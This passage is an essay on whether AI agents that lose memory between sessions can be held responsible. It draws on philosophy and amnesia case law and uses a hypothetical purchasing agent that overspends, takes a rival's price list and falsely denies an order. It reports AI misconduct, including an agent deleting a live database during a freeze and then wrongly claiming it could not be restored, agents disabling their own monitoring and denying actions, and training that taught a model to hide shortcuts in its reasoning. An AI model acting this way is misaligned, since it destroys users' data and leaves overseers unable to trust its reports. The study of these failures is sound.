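Developers can also try to make an agent's account more honest. In *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions*, Joglekar, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained OpenAI's GPT-5 Thinking to follow its main answer with a second output reporting whether it had broken any instructions or policies. According to the ML Safety Newsletter, the researchers added this step to 25% of an otherwise ordinary training process.

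The confession earns a reward only for honesty, and the model keeps any reward it got for the original task, even if it cheated. *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares this to an "anonymous tip line" that pays wrongdoers for turning themselves in and lets them keep the proceeds. The idea is that a model with nothing to lose by confessing has no reason to learn to hide things.

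Joglekar and colleagues then tested the model in unfamiliar situations, including ones designed to reveal scheming and cheating on tasks. When its main answer contained a lie or left out a shortcoming, the model often admitted this in the confession. Training improved honesty only modestly.

But a confession covers only what the model did in its most recent response, as *Teaching Models to Tell the Truth* explains. A confession from Thursday's instance would not cover Monday's overspending, though Monday's instance could have confessed to it at the time. A firm that wants to benefit from this training should have its software request a confession before each session ends and save the result where later instances can't change it.

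Even then, an instance can only admit to what it noticed. If an automatic summary had left out the €20,000 limit before Monday's instance placed the order, that instance could honestly report that it had followed every instruction it had.

### Admissions and denials in practice

An incident from July 2025 shows how an agent's account can mix true and false statements. An agent from the coding company Replit deleted data from entrepreneur Jason Lemkin's live database during a freeze on changes. SFist (2025) reported that the agent called this a "catastrophic failure of judgment" and said it had "panicked". The agent's admission was correct, and Fortune (2025) quoted Replit's chief executive confirming the deletion. But the agent's use of "panicked", which is how a person might explain such a mistake, is no evidence that anything like panic caused the deletion.

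The agent also told Lemkin that he couldn't restore the database. According to Lemkin's posts, which LatestLY reproduced, he later tried and succeeded. The confession seemed frank, which may have made this false claim more believable.

The agent could evidently describe the deletion, so forgetting doesn't explain its mistake. But restoring the database could have caused some forgetting. The Stack pointed out that Replit's documentation described a rollback feature that restores an earlier version of the database and returns the AI's conversation to the same point. After a rollback, an agent might truthfully report that it has no record of deleting anything.

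OpenAI disclosed in October 2026 that an agent had falsely denied one of its actions to a user, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). A false denial on its own doesn't show that an agent is lying. Thursday's instance said something false about the pumps because the order was missing from its context. If the order had been there, the instance could have been lying, or it could have overlooked the order among thousands of lines of other text.

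### Reasoning written at the time

Many models write out their reasoning before they act. If the firm kept the reasoning that Monday's instance wrote, that record is better evidence than any account Thursday's instance can give, because it dates from the time of the order and may have influenced the order. But the written reasoning can leave out what an investigator is looking for.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), gives an example from a small training run, separate from any production model, in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. During training, signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions rose by 26%, while shortcut-related language in its reasoning fell by 61%. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a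 comparable run where the reasoning was hidden from the training process, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, so the penalty probably taught the model not to mention them.

Even at the start of this run, about one shortcut in nine went unmentioned. If the instance wrote "I'll download the rival's price list, although I don't have permission" in Monday's reasoning, that is strong evidence that it didn't take the list by mistake. If it never mentioned permission, it may not have considered it, or may have considered it without writing anything down.

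### Telling "cannot recall" from "will not say"

A denial from an instance that had no access to Monday's records deserves no weight. An apology deserves little more, because an instance that accepts the premise of an accusation will often apologise even if the accusation is false. An explanation is more useful, but only as a lead to investigate. Lindsey cites earlier work in which models showed some ability to predict their own behaviour, so Thursday's instance may make a decent guess about what a copy of itself would have done. If it suggests that Monday's instance applied the limit to each pump instead of the whole order, somebody should check whether that happened.

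When a person claims amnesia, a court may have to judge whether they are faking it. With an AI agent, an investigator can often check what the instance had available:

1. Recover everything in the instance's context when it answered, including its instructions, any notes the software had loaded, and the results of its searches. The weights won't contain the order unless someone has since trained the model on Monday's transcript.
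2. If the order isn't in the context, find out which records the instance could have opened. With no access to any, it could not have known. If it had access to the order history and didn't look, it answered carelessly.
3. If the order is in the context, look for an instruction to keep it private. A line such as "never discuss orders with suppliers" would mean that the firm had caused the silence.
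4. Give the same context and question to new instances several times, changing one thing at a time.

The last step helps distinguish oversight from concealment. If new instances report the order once its record moves to the top of the context, Thursday's instance probably missed it. If they report it only after someone removes the privacy instruction, Thursday's instance was probably withholding it. If they keep denying a plainly visible order without being instructed to, the developer needs to explain why.

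Anthropic uses a similar approach to judge whether a model missed a harm or recognised it and went ahead. Its researchers look at what the model appeared to believe and what alternatives it had. They also cautiously consider its written reasoning and check how its behaviour changes in slightly different runs.

The firm can investigate the order itself in the same way. The log showed that Monday's instance had opened an email asking for 500 pumps, but not that the email caused the order. Suppose the firm recreates the context from just before the order and runs it 20 times with the email and 20 times without. If 17 of the runs with the email order 500 pumps and none of the runs without it do, the email very probably caused the order. This is much better evidence than anything Thursday's instance could say about its motives, but the firm can get it only if it kept Monday's full context and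 the developer still offers the same version of the model.

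## Does forgetting a wrong remove moral responsibility for it?

Even if the firm has worked out why Monday's instance acted as it did, it still has to decide whether the agent it has on Thursday deserves any blame. The stolen price list is a better test case for this question than the pumps.

Philosophers have argued for more than three centuries about whether people remain to blame for what they can't remember. Applying their arguments about humans to an AI agent assumes that it can rightly be blamed at all, which is disputed. Clarke, in *Still Guilty*, gives conditions that most philosophers would accept as enough for blame: the wrongdoer acted freely, from malevolent motives and knowing that the act was wrong, with no history of manipulation or extreme deprivation to excuse it. Monday's instance may not have met them. If it wasn't blameworthy on Monday, no blame can pass to Thursday's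 instance, and only the people and firms around the agent are left to consider. The rest of this section assumes that Monday's instance was blameworthy.

### Locke's argument

The classic argument for excusing people who have forgotten comes from John Locke. It appears in *Chapter XXVII* of the second book of *An Essay Concerning Human Understanding*, which Locke added to the second edition in 1694. The argument has five steps:

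1. A person is a thinking being that can consider itself as the same self at different times and places. "Person" is also a "forensic" term, which means that we use it to assign actions, and the merit or blame for them, to beings who can understand a law.
2. Reward or punishment for an act is just only if it falls on the person who did it.
3. What makes someone the same person over time is having the same consciousness. Having the same body or the same soul isn't enough.
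4. Someone who is not conscious of a past act, and never can be again, is therefore not the person who did it.
5. So it is unjust to punish them for it.

Locke defended the third step with imaginary cases. If a prince's consciousness moved into a cobbler's body, everyone would see that the resulting person was the prince, accountable only for the prince's actions. If two separate consciousnesses used one body, one by day and the other by night, they would be two persons. If Socrates awake was never conscious of what Socrates asleep had thought, punishing the waking Socrates for those thoughts would be like punishing a man for what his identical twin did.

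The comparison with twins fits the purchasing agent because Monday's and Thursday's instances have identical weights, but Thursday's context contains nothing from Monday's. On Locke's account, Thursday's instance is no more guilty of taking the price list than the innocent twin is of what his brother did.

That conclusion depends on the words "never can be again" in the fourth step. Locke was discussing memories lost permanently, and he noted that people sometimes recover a memory after twenty years. Monday's transcript may still exist, so the loss may not be permanent until somebody deletes it. But it is unclear whether loading the transcript into Thursday's instance would restore consciousness of the act or only supply information about it.

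Locke also saw that a mind might seem to remember doing something that somebody else had done. He couldn't rule this out, but trusted that God would not let anyone be punished because of such an error. A firm's software has no similar safeguard. If someone copied another agent's notes into the purchasing agent's memory store, Thursday's instance could read "I downloaded the price list" and have no way to tell that the "I" was a different agent.

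### The drunkard and the problem of proof

One objection to Locke's view is that courts punish people for what they did while drunk, even if they remember nothing about it. Locke replied that courts do this because they can't tell real forgetting from pretence. The act "is proved against him, but want of consciousness cannot be proved for him". Locke thought that at the Last Judgement, when all secrets are known, nobody would have to answer for something they knew nothing of.

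Boeker's *Locke on Relations, Identity, Persons, and Personal Identity* describes an exchange of letters between Locke and his friend William Molyneux. Molyneux agreed with Locke about sleepwalkers but thought drunkards were different, because they usually choose to drink, and one crime can't excuse another. Locke answered that if it were just to punish a man for a drunken act he was admittedly not conscious of, "it overturns my hypothesis". He asked whether Molyneux would also punish a man who committed a crime in a frenzy brought on by a fever he got from drinking. If not, Locke saw no reason to treat drunkenness without a fever differently.

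Locke defended courts that punish people for acts they don't remember because the courts cannot prove that someone is not conscious of a past act. That uncertainty largely disappears with an AI instance. An investigator can recover everything that was in Thursday's context and show that it contained nothing about the price list. If being conscious of an act requires at least some information about it, this proves that the instance was not conscious of the act. By Locke's reasoning, a court would then have no excuse for punishing the instance now and leaving God to correct the error.

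But a firm that can prove its agent has no memory of a wrong can also cause that memory loss, for example by deleting the agent's notes every night. Locke's argument does not resolve this problem, because it depends only on what the accused is conscious of, regardless of how the memory was lost.

Molyneux's objection is stronger here because it doesn't depend on the difficulty of reading minds. It bases blame on an earlier choice that led to the later state. A drunkard made that choice himself, but with an AI agent, the firm usually chose the memory settings or the developer chose the defaults. By Molyneux's reasoning, then, the blame would fall on the firm or developer rather than on Thursday's instance.

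### Reid, Butler and what Locke meant by "consciousness"

In 1785, the Scottish philosopher Thomas Reid took Locke's "consciousness" to mean memory and argued that, on this reading, Locke's theory contradicts itself. In his example, a schoolmaster flogs a boy for robbing an orchard. As a young officer, the boy captures an enemy flag and still remembers the flogging. As an old general, he remembers capturing the flag but has completely forgotten the flogging.

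If memory makes someone the same person, the general is the same person as the officer, and the officer is the same person as the boy. Identity is transitive (if A is B and B is C, then A is C), so the general must be the boy. But he doesn't remember what happened to the boy, so by the same theory he is not the boy. According to Boeker, Berkeley had raised a similar problem in 1732.

The same contradiction could arise with the purchasing agent if reading a note counted as remembering. Suppose Monday's instance leaves a note about the price list. Wednesday's instance reads it and replaces it with a note about its own work. Thursday's instance reads only the second note. Thursday's instance would then be the same person as Wednesday's, and Wednesday's the same person as Monday's, but Thursday's would not be the same person as Monday's.

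The usual repair to Locke's theory is to require only a chain of overlapping memories. The general is then the same person as the boy, because the general remembers being the officer and the officer remembered being the boy. This restores transitivity, but the theory loses its appeal to anyone who wants to excuse the forgetful, because the general would be responsible for robbing the orchard although he remembers nothing about it.

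Joseph Butler objected in 1736 that the memory theory of personal identity is circular. Someone can *remember* taking a price list only if they took it. Otherwise they merely seem to remember. We therefore need to know who took the list before we can say whether anyone remembers taking it, and can't use the memory to explain who took it. The note copied from another agent's store illustrates the problem. Reading a first-person note can't establish that Thursday's instance took the list, because the note records that instance's past only if the instance already counts as the same agent that wrote it.

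Derek Parfit later tried to avoid the circle with "quasi-memory", which is like memory except that it doesn't presuppose that the person who has it also had the original experience. On this account, the copied note would be a quasi-memory of somebody's act, and something else would have to show whose act it was.

Both objections may misread Locke. Strawson (2015), in *'The Secrets of All Hearts'*, argues that Locke did not use "consciousness" to mean memory, and that critics have overlooked the "concernment" that always accompanies consciousness, roughly the special concern we have for ourselves. Boeker also thinks memory is only part of what Locke meant, because he wrote of being conscious of present and future actions too. If the question is which past acts someone is still concerned in as their own, the old general can without contradiction be responsible for taking the flag but not for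 robbing the orchard.

Strawson discusses people who know they did something but no longer remember doing it "from the inside". For example, a man might know he once fell out of a boat but not remember the water rushing up at him. Such people can still feel responsible for what they did, and Strawson suggests that this feeling may itself show that they are concerned in the act in the way Locke required.

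On this reading, inspecting Thursday's context settles less than it seemed to. The instance could learn about the price list from the log, and the question would then be whether it was concerned in that act as its own. Nobody has a good test for this, and an apology wouldn't work as one because it is too easy to prompt an instance to apologize.

### Does blame last?

In February 2008 the Polish television presenter Maciej Zientarski crashed a Ferrari into a bridge pillar, and his passenger died. Practical Ethics' *Amnesia and remorse* reports that cameras had recorded the car at 140 to 150 km/h in a 50 km/h zone, and asks how much remorse we should expect from a driver who can't remember such a crash. Recent philosophers would disagree about whether such a driver is still to blame.

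Clarke thinks that forgetting a wrong does not remove responsibility for it, because blameworthiness is permanent. Someone guilty of a moral offence stays guilty of it, whatever they do later. Anyone guilty of an offence is culpable for it, anyone culpable is to blame, and being to blame means being blameworthy. By "blame" Clarke means an attitude such as resentment, which people can have without expressing it, so the claim is not that wrongdoers deserve punishment forever. Clarke compares blameworthiness to a court's guilty verdict rather than its sentence. A thief who has served the full sentence is still guilty of the theft.

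Clarke is responding to Khoury and Matheson's *Is Blameworthiness Forever?*, which rejects the view that someone who is blameworthy for a wrong stays blameworthy forever. Khoury and Matheson suspect that some philosophers who hold this view have confused two claims. It will always be true that a thief was blameworthy on the day of the theft, but it doesn't follow that the thief will always be blameworthy, just as someone who was once a fast swimmer may not be one now.

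Khoury and Matheson's main example is Leon. At 30, he drinks from an island well that lets him live for centuries, and he massacres the island's inhabitants. His personality changes no faster than anyone else's, but by 530 he has the mind of a moral saint, with no memory of the massacre and none of the beliefs or desires that led to it. He is still the same person under the standard theories of personal identity, because an unbroken biological and psychological chain links him to the killer. Khoury and Matheson conclude that he is no longer blameworthy. In their view, blame attributes a flaw to someone, and Leon at 530 has no flaw of the relevant kind. How much blame remains depends on how many direct psychological connections still hold between the wrongdoer now and at the time of the wrong.

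Clarke answers that having committed mass murder is "a pretty big flaw", and that Leon still has it. Clarke also points out that the dead have no psychological connections to anything. If blame required such connections, nobody could fittingly blame Hitler today, which Clarke finds incredible. Khoury and Matheson accept that we can still say Hitler was blameworthy in 1945, but Clarke thinks we also rightly blame him now.

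Clarke seems to have the better argument about the dead. But the disagreement about Leon matters less in practice than it first appears, because Clarke allows that Leon's amnesia and saintly character might be good reasons not to blame him, even though blame would still fit what he did.

In *Memory and Punishment*, Birch (2000) argues that people are responsible for a past wrong only if they remember doing it and remember themselves and their life at the time. An offender who has lost the memory of that period should therefore escape punishment, even if their character and moral beliefs haven't changed and they remember most of the rest of their life. Birch wants sentencing to reflect this, which would matter in cases like *Madison v. Alabama*, where a condemned prisoner couldn't remember his crime.

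### Shared weights without a shared episode

Leon at 530 is the same person as the killer but has a different character. The case of the two AI instances is almost the reverse. Monday's and Thursday's instances have the same dispositions, to the extent that these come from the weights, but it is doubtful whether they are the same agent.

Birch's view gives the simplest answer. Unchanged character doesn't matter without memory, so Thursday's instance is not to blame.

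For Clarke, forgetting a wrong doesn't reduce blame for it, but we still have to determine who the wrongdoer was. If it was the standing agent, with its name and account, then that agent is still blameworthy on Thursday and always will be. If it was Monday's instance alone, that instance remains blameworthy even though it has ended, as a dead villain does, and Thursday's instance did nothing wrong. Clarke's argument doesn't settle which of these is right, because it is about how long blame lasts once we know who is to blame.

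On Khoury and Matheson's view, whether Thursday's instance is responsible depends on what led Monday's instance to take the list. If the cause was something in its context, such as a planted email, that influence ended with the session, and little or nothing connects Thursday's instance to the act. If the cause was a general readiness to use any file it could reach, that readiness is in the weights and still there on Thursday. The firm could tell which by rerunning Monday's context with and without the email.

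Even then, it is unclear whether a shared disposition is the right kind of connection. Khoury and Matheson require the earlier state to have caused the later one, but training caused the dispositions of both instances, and Monday's instance did nothing to cause Thursday's. They also describe twins, Barry and Larry, and assume that Larry isn't to blame for a robbery Barry committed, however alike they are. By that standard, Thursday's instance isn't to blame for what Monday's instance did.

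The model's weights lasted from Monday to Thursday, and arguably so did the disposition, but a shared disposition seems to be a reason to correct the model rather than to blame each instance of it. The same weights also run at thousands of other firms. If they were enough to pass on blame, every instance of the model would share the blame for the price list, including one helping a student with homework in another country, which is hard to accept.

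### Responsibility without being the same agent

Responsibility may not depend on whether Monday's and Thursday's instances are one agent. In *Time-Slice Agency and Moral Responsibility*, Sebo argues that even on the extreme view that each of us becomes a new agent every few seconds, we would still be responsible for most of our past actions, in the ways that people are already responsible for what others do. Sebo compares our temporary selves to a country's successive administrations, each of which continues earlier policies and inherits earlier obligations even though it didn't perform its predecessors' actions.

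Sebo doesn't discuss AI, but successive instances of an agent resemble these short-lived selves more closely than humans do. Four of the relations Sebo describes could apply to such instances.

People who act on a shared intention are each responsible for their part in what the group does, even if they act at different times and for different reasons. Both instances were working to keep the firm supplied, so Thursday's instance has a part in the purchasing as a whole. But it is complicit in taking the price list only if it shared an aim that the theft served, such as undercutting the rival by any available means.

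**Indirect responsibility.** People can be to blame for the foreseeable results of what they do, including other people's wrongs. Thursday's instance couldn't have caused anything that happened on Monday. But Monday's instance might bear some responsibility for Thursday's false denial if it could have left a note about the order and should have foreseen that a later instance would need one.

Sebo imagines identical twins with the same character who both drive home drunk on the same night. One gets home safely and the other kills a child. The lucky twin isn't to blame for the death, but the family could reasonably ask what it reveals about him. Monday's theft is likewise evidence about Thursday's instance. If that instance would have taken the list in the same situation, it is open to criticism for that disposition, even though it took nothing.

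Somebody can be liable for an act they had no part in, in the sense that they have a duty to take responsibility for it. A new president may have to apologise for a war that an earlier one started, because representing the country is part of the job. Thursday's instance similarly represents the firm's purchasing operation. An heir who discovers that the family fortune came from selling drugs should give it back or donate it. If the rival's price list is still in a shared folder and the instance uses it to negotiate, the instance is in something like the heir's position, although the firm gets the money.

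Sebo's distinctions also help with cases of partial change. In one example, a man has an affair on a trip that brings out an unfamiliar side of him, then returns to his normal self and confesses. Sebo thinks his normal self isn't complicit in the affair, but is still open to some criticism and must make amends. In another version, the normal self lies to hide the affair and is to blame for the cover-up. Thursday's instance told the supplier something false but didn't intend to hide anything, so it is closer to the man who confesses, provided it corrects the record once somebody shows it the log.

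The firm can reload Monday's transcript, or it can replace the model and keep the agent's notes. The table applies each view to these cases, assuming the theft came from a disposition in the weights.

| View | Same model, no record | Same model, transcript reloaded | New model, old notes kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locke, if consciousness means memory | Not to blame | To blame if reloading restores consciousness of the act | Probably not to blame |
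| Birch | Not to blame | To blame if reloading restores memory of the act and its setting | Probably not to blame |
| Khoury and Matheson | To blame only if shared weights count as a direct connection | More connected, so possibly more to blame | Little or no blame |
| Clarke, if the standing agent did it | To blame | To blame | To blame if the agent survives the change |
| Clarke, if one instance did it | Not to blame | Not to blame, unless this continues the same instance | Not to blame |
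| Sebo | Criticizable and liable | Criticizable and liable | Liable, but criticizable only if the new model is similar |

On Sebo's view, a shared disposition is therefore enough to justify criticism. It is enough to justify blame only on a generous reading of Khoury and Matheson, and it is not enough on any of the other views.

An instance that isn't to blame for a wrong can still have duties because of it. Khoury and Matheson think that Leon at 530 might have to explain himself to people who reasonably believe he is guilty, acknowledge the harm and express regret. They think he might also owe the victims compensation if he benefited from the massacre. Liability in Sebo's sense leads to similar duties. For Thursday's instance, they would include searching the log, withdrawing its false statement to the supplier, refusing to use the price list and alerting a manager. It can do all of this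 without memory or guilt, but it can't compensate the rival because it owns nothing.

### Forgetting a wrong and forgetting a duty

All these arguments are about people who do something wrong and later forget it. Bernecker, in *On the Blameworthiness of Forgetting*, separates this from cases where the forgetting itself leads to harm, as when a parent forgets a baby in a hot car. The agent's case involves both. By Thursday it no longer remembers taking the price list on Monday, and its missing memory also leads it to tell the supplier, falsely, that the firm placed no order. Even if the amnesia excuses the theft, it may not excuse the false statement.

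Strictly speaking, only the standing agent can have forgotten what happened on Monday. Bernecker describes forgetting as losing, or losing access to, something once learned, and Thursday's instance never learned about it.

How the memory was lost also matters. Bernecker compares two people accused of the same wrong, neither of whom can remember it. One lost the memory through no fault of their own, which might reduce their responsibility. The other took a forgetting pill before committing the wrong. Even Bernecker, who gives memory the most weight, follows Birch in saying that this deliberate forgetting is no excuse.

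In Bernecker's example, a wrongdoer takes a pill to forget what he did. An ordinary setting can do the same for an AI agent. A firm that wanted a rival's prices could start a session with no memory store, let the instance take the list, and delete the transcript afterwards. Here, though, the firm chose the forgetting and the instance took the list. A later instance with no memory of this might still be innocent, but the firm would not be, and it couldn't use its agent's amnesia as an excuse.

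People can also be to blame for forgetting something unintentionally. According to the tracing account in philosophy, someone who does wrong in ignorance can be to blame if the ignorance came from an earlier choice that they understood and controlled. The philosopher Holly Smith called this earlier choice, such as not writing down an appointment, a "benighting act". Several such choices might have led to Thursday's false denial. Monday's instance may have left no note, the firm may have attached no memory store, or Thursday's instance may have had access to the order history and not looked. The denial traces back to a choice by Thursday's instance only in the last case.

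Bernecker doesn't think tracing explains every case of blameworthy forgetting, because people sometimes seem blameworthy even when they did all that anyone could reasonably expect. This problem is less likely to matter for an AI agent, because a firm can make its agent forget everything or give it access to a complete record. Human beings have only partial control over what they remember. In one experiment Bernecker cites, people told to forget recalled about 24% fewer personal events from the previous week than people told to remember.

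Experiments suggest that ordinary people also consider whether someone could have prevented the forgetting. *Forgetting and blame* (Stanley and Sinnott-Armstrong, 2026) reports seven preregistered experiments with 6,181 participants. People who attributed a failure to forgetting usually received more blame than they would have otherwise, because participants tended to think those people could and should have prevented the forgetting. This also affected judgements about compensation. Forgetting reduced blame only when it seemed harder to prevent, because the person had tried to remember or had a cognitive impairment.

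Earlier findings only partly match these. Murray, Murray and colleagues (2019), in *Responsibility for forgetting*, found that people's judgements depended on how much stress the forgetful person was under, but not on how much care they had taken over the forgotten task. Taking care over a task may differ from making an effort to remember it, so the results don't necessarily conflict. The paper opens with a real example of such a lapse, in which a Missouri resident stepped outside while heating cooking oil, forgot about it, and caused a fire that did about $57,000 of damage.

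Both sets of studies were about people who forgot to do something they should have done. They don't show whether people would blame a thief less for forgetting the theft, so they can't settle the dispute between Clarke and Birch. They are more relevant to Thursday's false denial. The participants were judging human beings, but a supplier would probably see an agent's lapse as even easier to prevent, since somebody could have turned on its memory or told it to check the order history. If the firm explains that its agent forgot, the supplier may well blame the firm more than if the firm had given no reason.

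## How do courts treat people who cannot remember what they did?

Courts have tried many defendants who say they can't remember the crime, usually without deciding whether forgetting reduces blame. They ask three narrower questions, each about a different time. Guilt depends on what the defendant did and intended when the crime took place. Fitness for trial depends on whether the defendant can follow the proceedings and work with a lawyer during the trial. Fitness for punishment, which in the United States comes up mainly before executions, depends on whether the prisoner understands why the state is punishing them. Memory loss alone doesn't rule out any of the three, but it can matter when combined with something else, such as missing evidence or dementia.

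Tysse (2005) points out in *The Right to an "Imperfect" Trial* that a gap in memory can still be evidence about guilt. People who acted without knowing what they were doing, for example because of illness or intoxication, may remember nothing afterwards, so their amnesia gives some support to the claim that they lacked the required intent. But the purchasing agent's ignorance is no evidence that anything was unusual about the taking of the price list, because Thursday's instance would know nothing about Monday no matter how Monday's instance had behaved.

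### The trial of Robert Wilson

At about 9 p.m. on 2 October 1964, two men with handkerchiefs over their faces robbed Gerald Fells at gunpoint in Washington, D.C., and stole his yellow Mustang. Some 20 minutes later, two men held up a pharmacy and took over $400 and three bottles of a drug. Police spotted the Mustang and chased it until it missed a curve and crashed into a tree. One of the two men inside was dead. The other, Robert Wilson, had a fractured skull and was unconscious for three weeks. Money, a gun, some of Fells's belongings and a bottle of the drug lay around the wreck.

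Wilson could remember nothing from the afternoon of the robberies until he woke up, and almost certainly never would. Unusually, the government accepted this. After a first hearing, the court found him unfit for trial and sent him to a psychiatric hospital, where he stayed 14 months until the hospital decided it had no grounds to keep him. At a second hearing, Judge McGuire found him fit. McGuire reasoned that amnesia should stop a prosecution only if the defendant's memory is crucial to the defence, and that nobody had shown Wilson's lawyer couldn't get substantially the same information elsewhere. Another judge then tried Wilson without a jury and convicted him of assault with a pistol and robbery. A pharmacy employee had identified him, and Fells testified that he "closely resembled" one of the robbers.

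The appeal, the D.C. Circuit's *Wilson v. United States* (1968), produced three opinions from three judges. Judge Wright, who wrote for the court, agreed with McGuire's approach but thought that a prediction made before the trial wasn't enough. Wright sent the case back and told the trial judge to make detailed written findings on how the amnesia had affected the trial, considering six factors:

1. How far the amnesia affected Wilson's ability to consult and help his lawyer.
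2. How far it affected his ability to testify for himself.
3. How far the defence could reconstruct the evidence from outside sources, including evidence about the crime and about any reasonably possible alibi.
4. How far the government helped with that reconstruction.
5. How strong the prosecution's case was, and in particular whether it ruled out every reasonable hypothesis of innocence.
6. Anything else that bore on whether the trial was fair.

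Wright added that if there was a substantial possibility that Wilson could have established an alibi or another defence with his memory intact, the judge had to presume that he would have done so. If the trial turned out to have been unfair, the government could try him again, and if it still couldn't overcome the unfairness, the court would dismiss the charges. Under this ruling, amnesia can end a prosecution, but only because of its effect on the evidence.

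Judge Leventhal agreed with the general approach but would have upheld the conviction immediately, and voted to send the case back only to avoid a three-way split. He thought that only reasonable possibilities of a forgotten defence should count, and that the trial judge had seen none. One can always imagine others, such as that Wilson's dead companion had forced him to take part. Leventhal wrote that if the evidence of what a man did is clear, a court can hold him to account and can also ask him "to hold himself to account if he is a man of conscience".

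Judge Fahy dissented. He thought no court could fairly try Wilson, because Wilson was "mentally absent" from the whole period in question. He didn't think the injuries relieved Wilson of responsibility, but trying him was much like trying him in his absence. A further hearing couldn't fix this, since Wilson would be no more able to help his lawyer there than he had been at the trial. Fahy contrasted him with people arrested long after an alleged drug sale. They may not remember where they were that day, but an innocent one can at least be certain of never having sold drugs, whereas Wilson couldn't be certain of anything about that period.

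Thursday's instance is in much the same position as Wilson. It doesn't remember what it has done, so a claim like "I would never take a rival's price list" would only be a guess from its general tendencies. But if the firm has kept Monday's context, it can rerun that context to see what the agent does. Nobody could recreate the evening of the robbery to see what Wilson would do, so outside reconstruction is a better substitute for memory in the agent's case than it was in his.

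### What other courts have done

In 2006 the Seventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld Rodney Andrews's conviction for a bank robbery in Wisconsin. According to *Amnesia and Competence to Stand Trial* (2007), a commentary in a journal of psychiatry and law, DNA from cigarette butts tied him to the robbery three years after it happened. Andrews said that heavy use of heroin and alcohol had left him unable to remember where he was or what he was doing for months around that date. The court listed five factors that can guide a judge: whether the defendant can take any part in the defence, whether the amnesia is temporary, whether others can reconstruct the crime and the defendant's whereabouts, whether access to government files would help, and how strong the government's case is.

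These largely overlap with Wright's six, but the Seventh Circuit refused to require a second set of findings after the trial. It thought judges already watch for signs of unfitness throughout, and noted that no other federal appeals court had followed Wilson on this point. The difference could matter in a case about an AI agent, because a firm's lawyers may believe before the trial that their records are complete and discover only under questioning that the logs don't show what the instance had read.

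English law is stricter towards the defendant. In *R v Podola*, Guenther Podola was accused of shooting a London detective in July 1959 and said he could not remember the events. A jury first had to decide whether the amnesia was genuine, and found that it wasn't. A second jury convicted him of murder, and he was hanged that November after his appeal failed. The Court of Criminal Appeal ruled that even genuine amnesia would not have made him unfit for trial, because he could understand the charge and follow the proceedings. It also ruled that the defence must prove unfitness if it raises the issue.

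Relying on a 1985 psychiatric study, Tysse reports that no American court had found a defendant unfit for trial solely because of amnesia. Wilson's first hearing looks like an exception, although the appeals court found it unclear why he had been hospitalized when he had no mental illness.

Courts have also considered whether prosecutors can use statements that a defendant has forgotten making. Police in Louisiana said that Reginald Atkins, a convicted felon who could not lawfully possess guns, had shown them a garage full of guns and told them that two of the rifles were his. While on bail, he suffered a brain injury that erased his memory of the conversation. The trial judge excluded the statements "in the interest of justice", since Atkins could not dispute whether or how he had made them. The Fifth Circuit reversed that decision in *United States v. Atkins* (2008), holding that a judge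 cannot exclude a statement in the interest of justice alone, without a basis in the rules of evidence or the Constitution. The ruling is narrow, since the court left open whether Atkins was fit for trial and designated the opinion as generally not precedent.

Judge Dennis agreed with the reversal but doubted that Atkins could get a fair trial. The government had admitted having no evidence beyond the statements and his physical possession of the rifles. Dennis compared this with an earlier fraud case in which the defendant had forgotten details of ten-year-old transactions. The trial judge's adviser had assumed that a complicated fraud would be harder to defend without memory. Dennis thought the opposite, because transactions leave records that both sides can check, while nobody had recorded the conversation in the garage.

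Dennis's distinction helps sort the purchasing agent's actions. The order for 500 pumps is like the fraud case because the supplier holds a signed document and the firm has a log. If a manager had told the agent in an unrecorded voice call that it could ignore the €20,000 limit, that would be closer to the conversation in the garage, because the firm and the manager could dispute the instruction and have no record to settle it.

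### Blackouts and faked amnesia

Courts are reluctant to make allowances for amnesia largely because defendants claim it so often. Tysse cites research in which 20 to 30% of violent offenders said they had forgotten the crime. Among 30 psychiatric patients who had killed someone, 60% claimed some amnesia. Researchers presume that at least a fifth of such claims are false, and some think faking is one of the most common explanations. Eyewitnesses to extreme violence rarely forget it, which casts doubt on the popular idea that a killer's mind goes blank from shock. People may still believe a false claim. In one simulation, more than 70% of participants thought it highly plausible that an offender had completely forgotten a crime involving drugs and strong emotions.

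Drink and drugs can cause genuine amnesia, so courts can't treat every such claim as a lie. Locke thought that courts punish the forgetful drunkard only because they can't tell whether he has really forgotten, but the judges in Wilson's case didn't rely on that reason. Leventhal compared Wilson to a defendant so drunk that he "passed out on his feet" at the time of the crime, and saw nothing unfair in convicting either of them on clear evidence. Drunkenness may show that a defendant lacked the specific intent that a crime such as robbery requires. Leventhal considered this separate from whether the defendant remembers the crime, and irrelevant to crimes that require no specific intent.

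Fahy replied that people who choose to drink can foresee some loss of memory, whereas Wilson had no reason to expect to lose three weeks of it. Fahy quoted the *Yale Law Journal*, which defined amnesia as voluntary only if someone acts intending to destroy a memory or "with the knowledge that amnesia will probably result".

By that definition, the purchasing agent's amnesia is voluntary if the firm knew how the product worked, although the firm made the choice, not the instance. Faked amnesia is a minor concern because an investigator can check what the instance had in its context. A court would do better to direct its suspicion at whoever chose the settings.

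### Understanding a punishment without remembering the crime

Vernon Madison killed a police officer in Alabama in 1985. A jury found him guilty of capital murder, and the trial court sentenced him to death. After he had several strokes, including major ones in 2015 and 2016, doctors diagnosed him with vascular dementia. He said he could no longer remember the murder. His lawyers argued that executing him would be cruel and unusual punishment, which the Eighth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids.

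In *Madison v. Alabama* (2019), the U.S. Supreme Court applied a test from an earlier case that bars an execution if mental illness prevents the prisoner from rationally understanding why the state wants to carry it out. Justice Kagan explained in the majority opinion that people can understand things they don't remember. Nobody alive remembers the American Civil War, yet people can understand it and its consequences. Few remember their first day at school, but someone whose mother says they were sent home for hitting a classmate can follow the story. In the same way, someone who "blacked out a crime" and learned about it later could appreciate why the state wanted to punish them.

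Memory loss can still make a prisoner unfit for execution if it combines with other impairments to destroy that understanding. One example in the opinion is a person who has difficulty keeping *any* memories, and so soon forgets whatever others tell them about the crime and the punishment. The Court sent the case back for a new decision on Madison's fitness because it couldn't be sure that the state judge had rejected Alabama's mistaken argument that only delusions could make a prisoner unfit. Three of the eight justices who took part dissented, arguing that Madison's lawyers had switched to a question the Court never agreed to hear.

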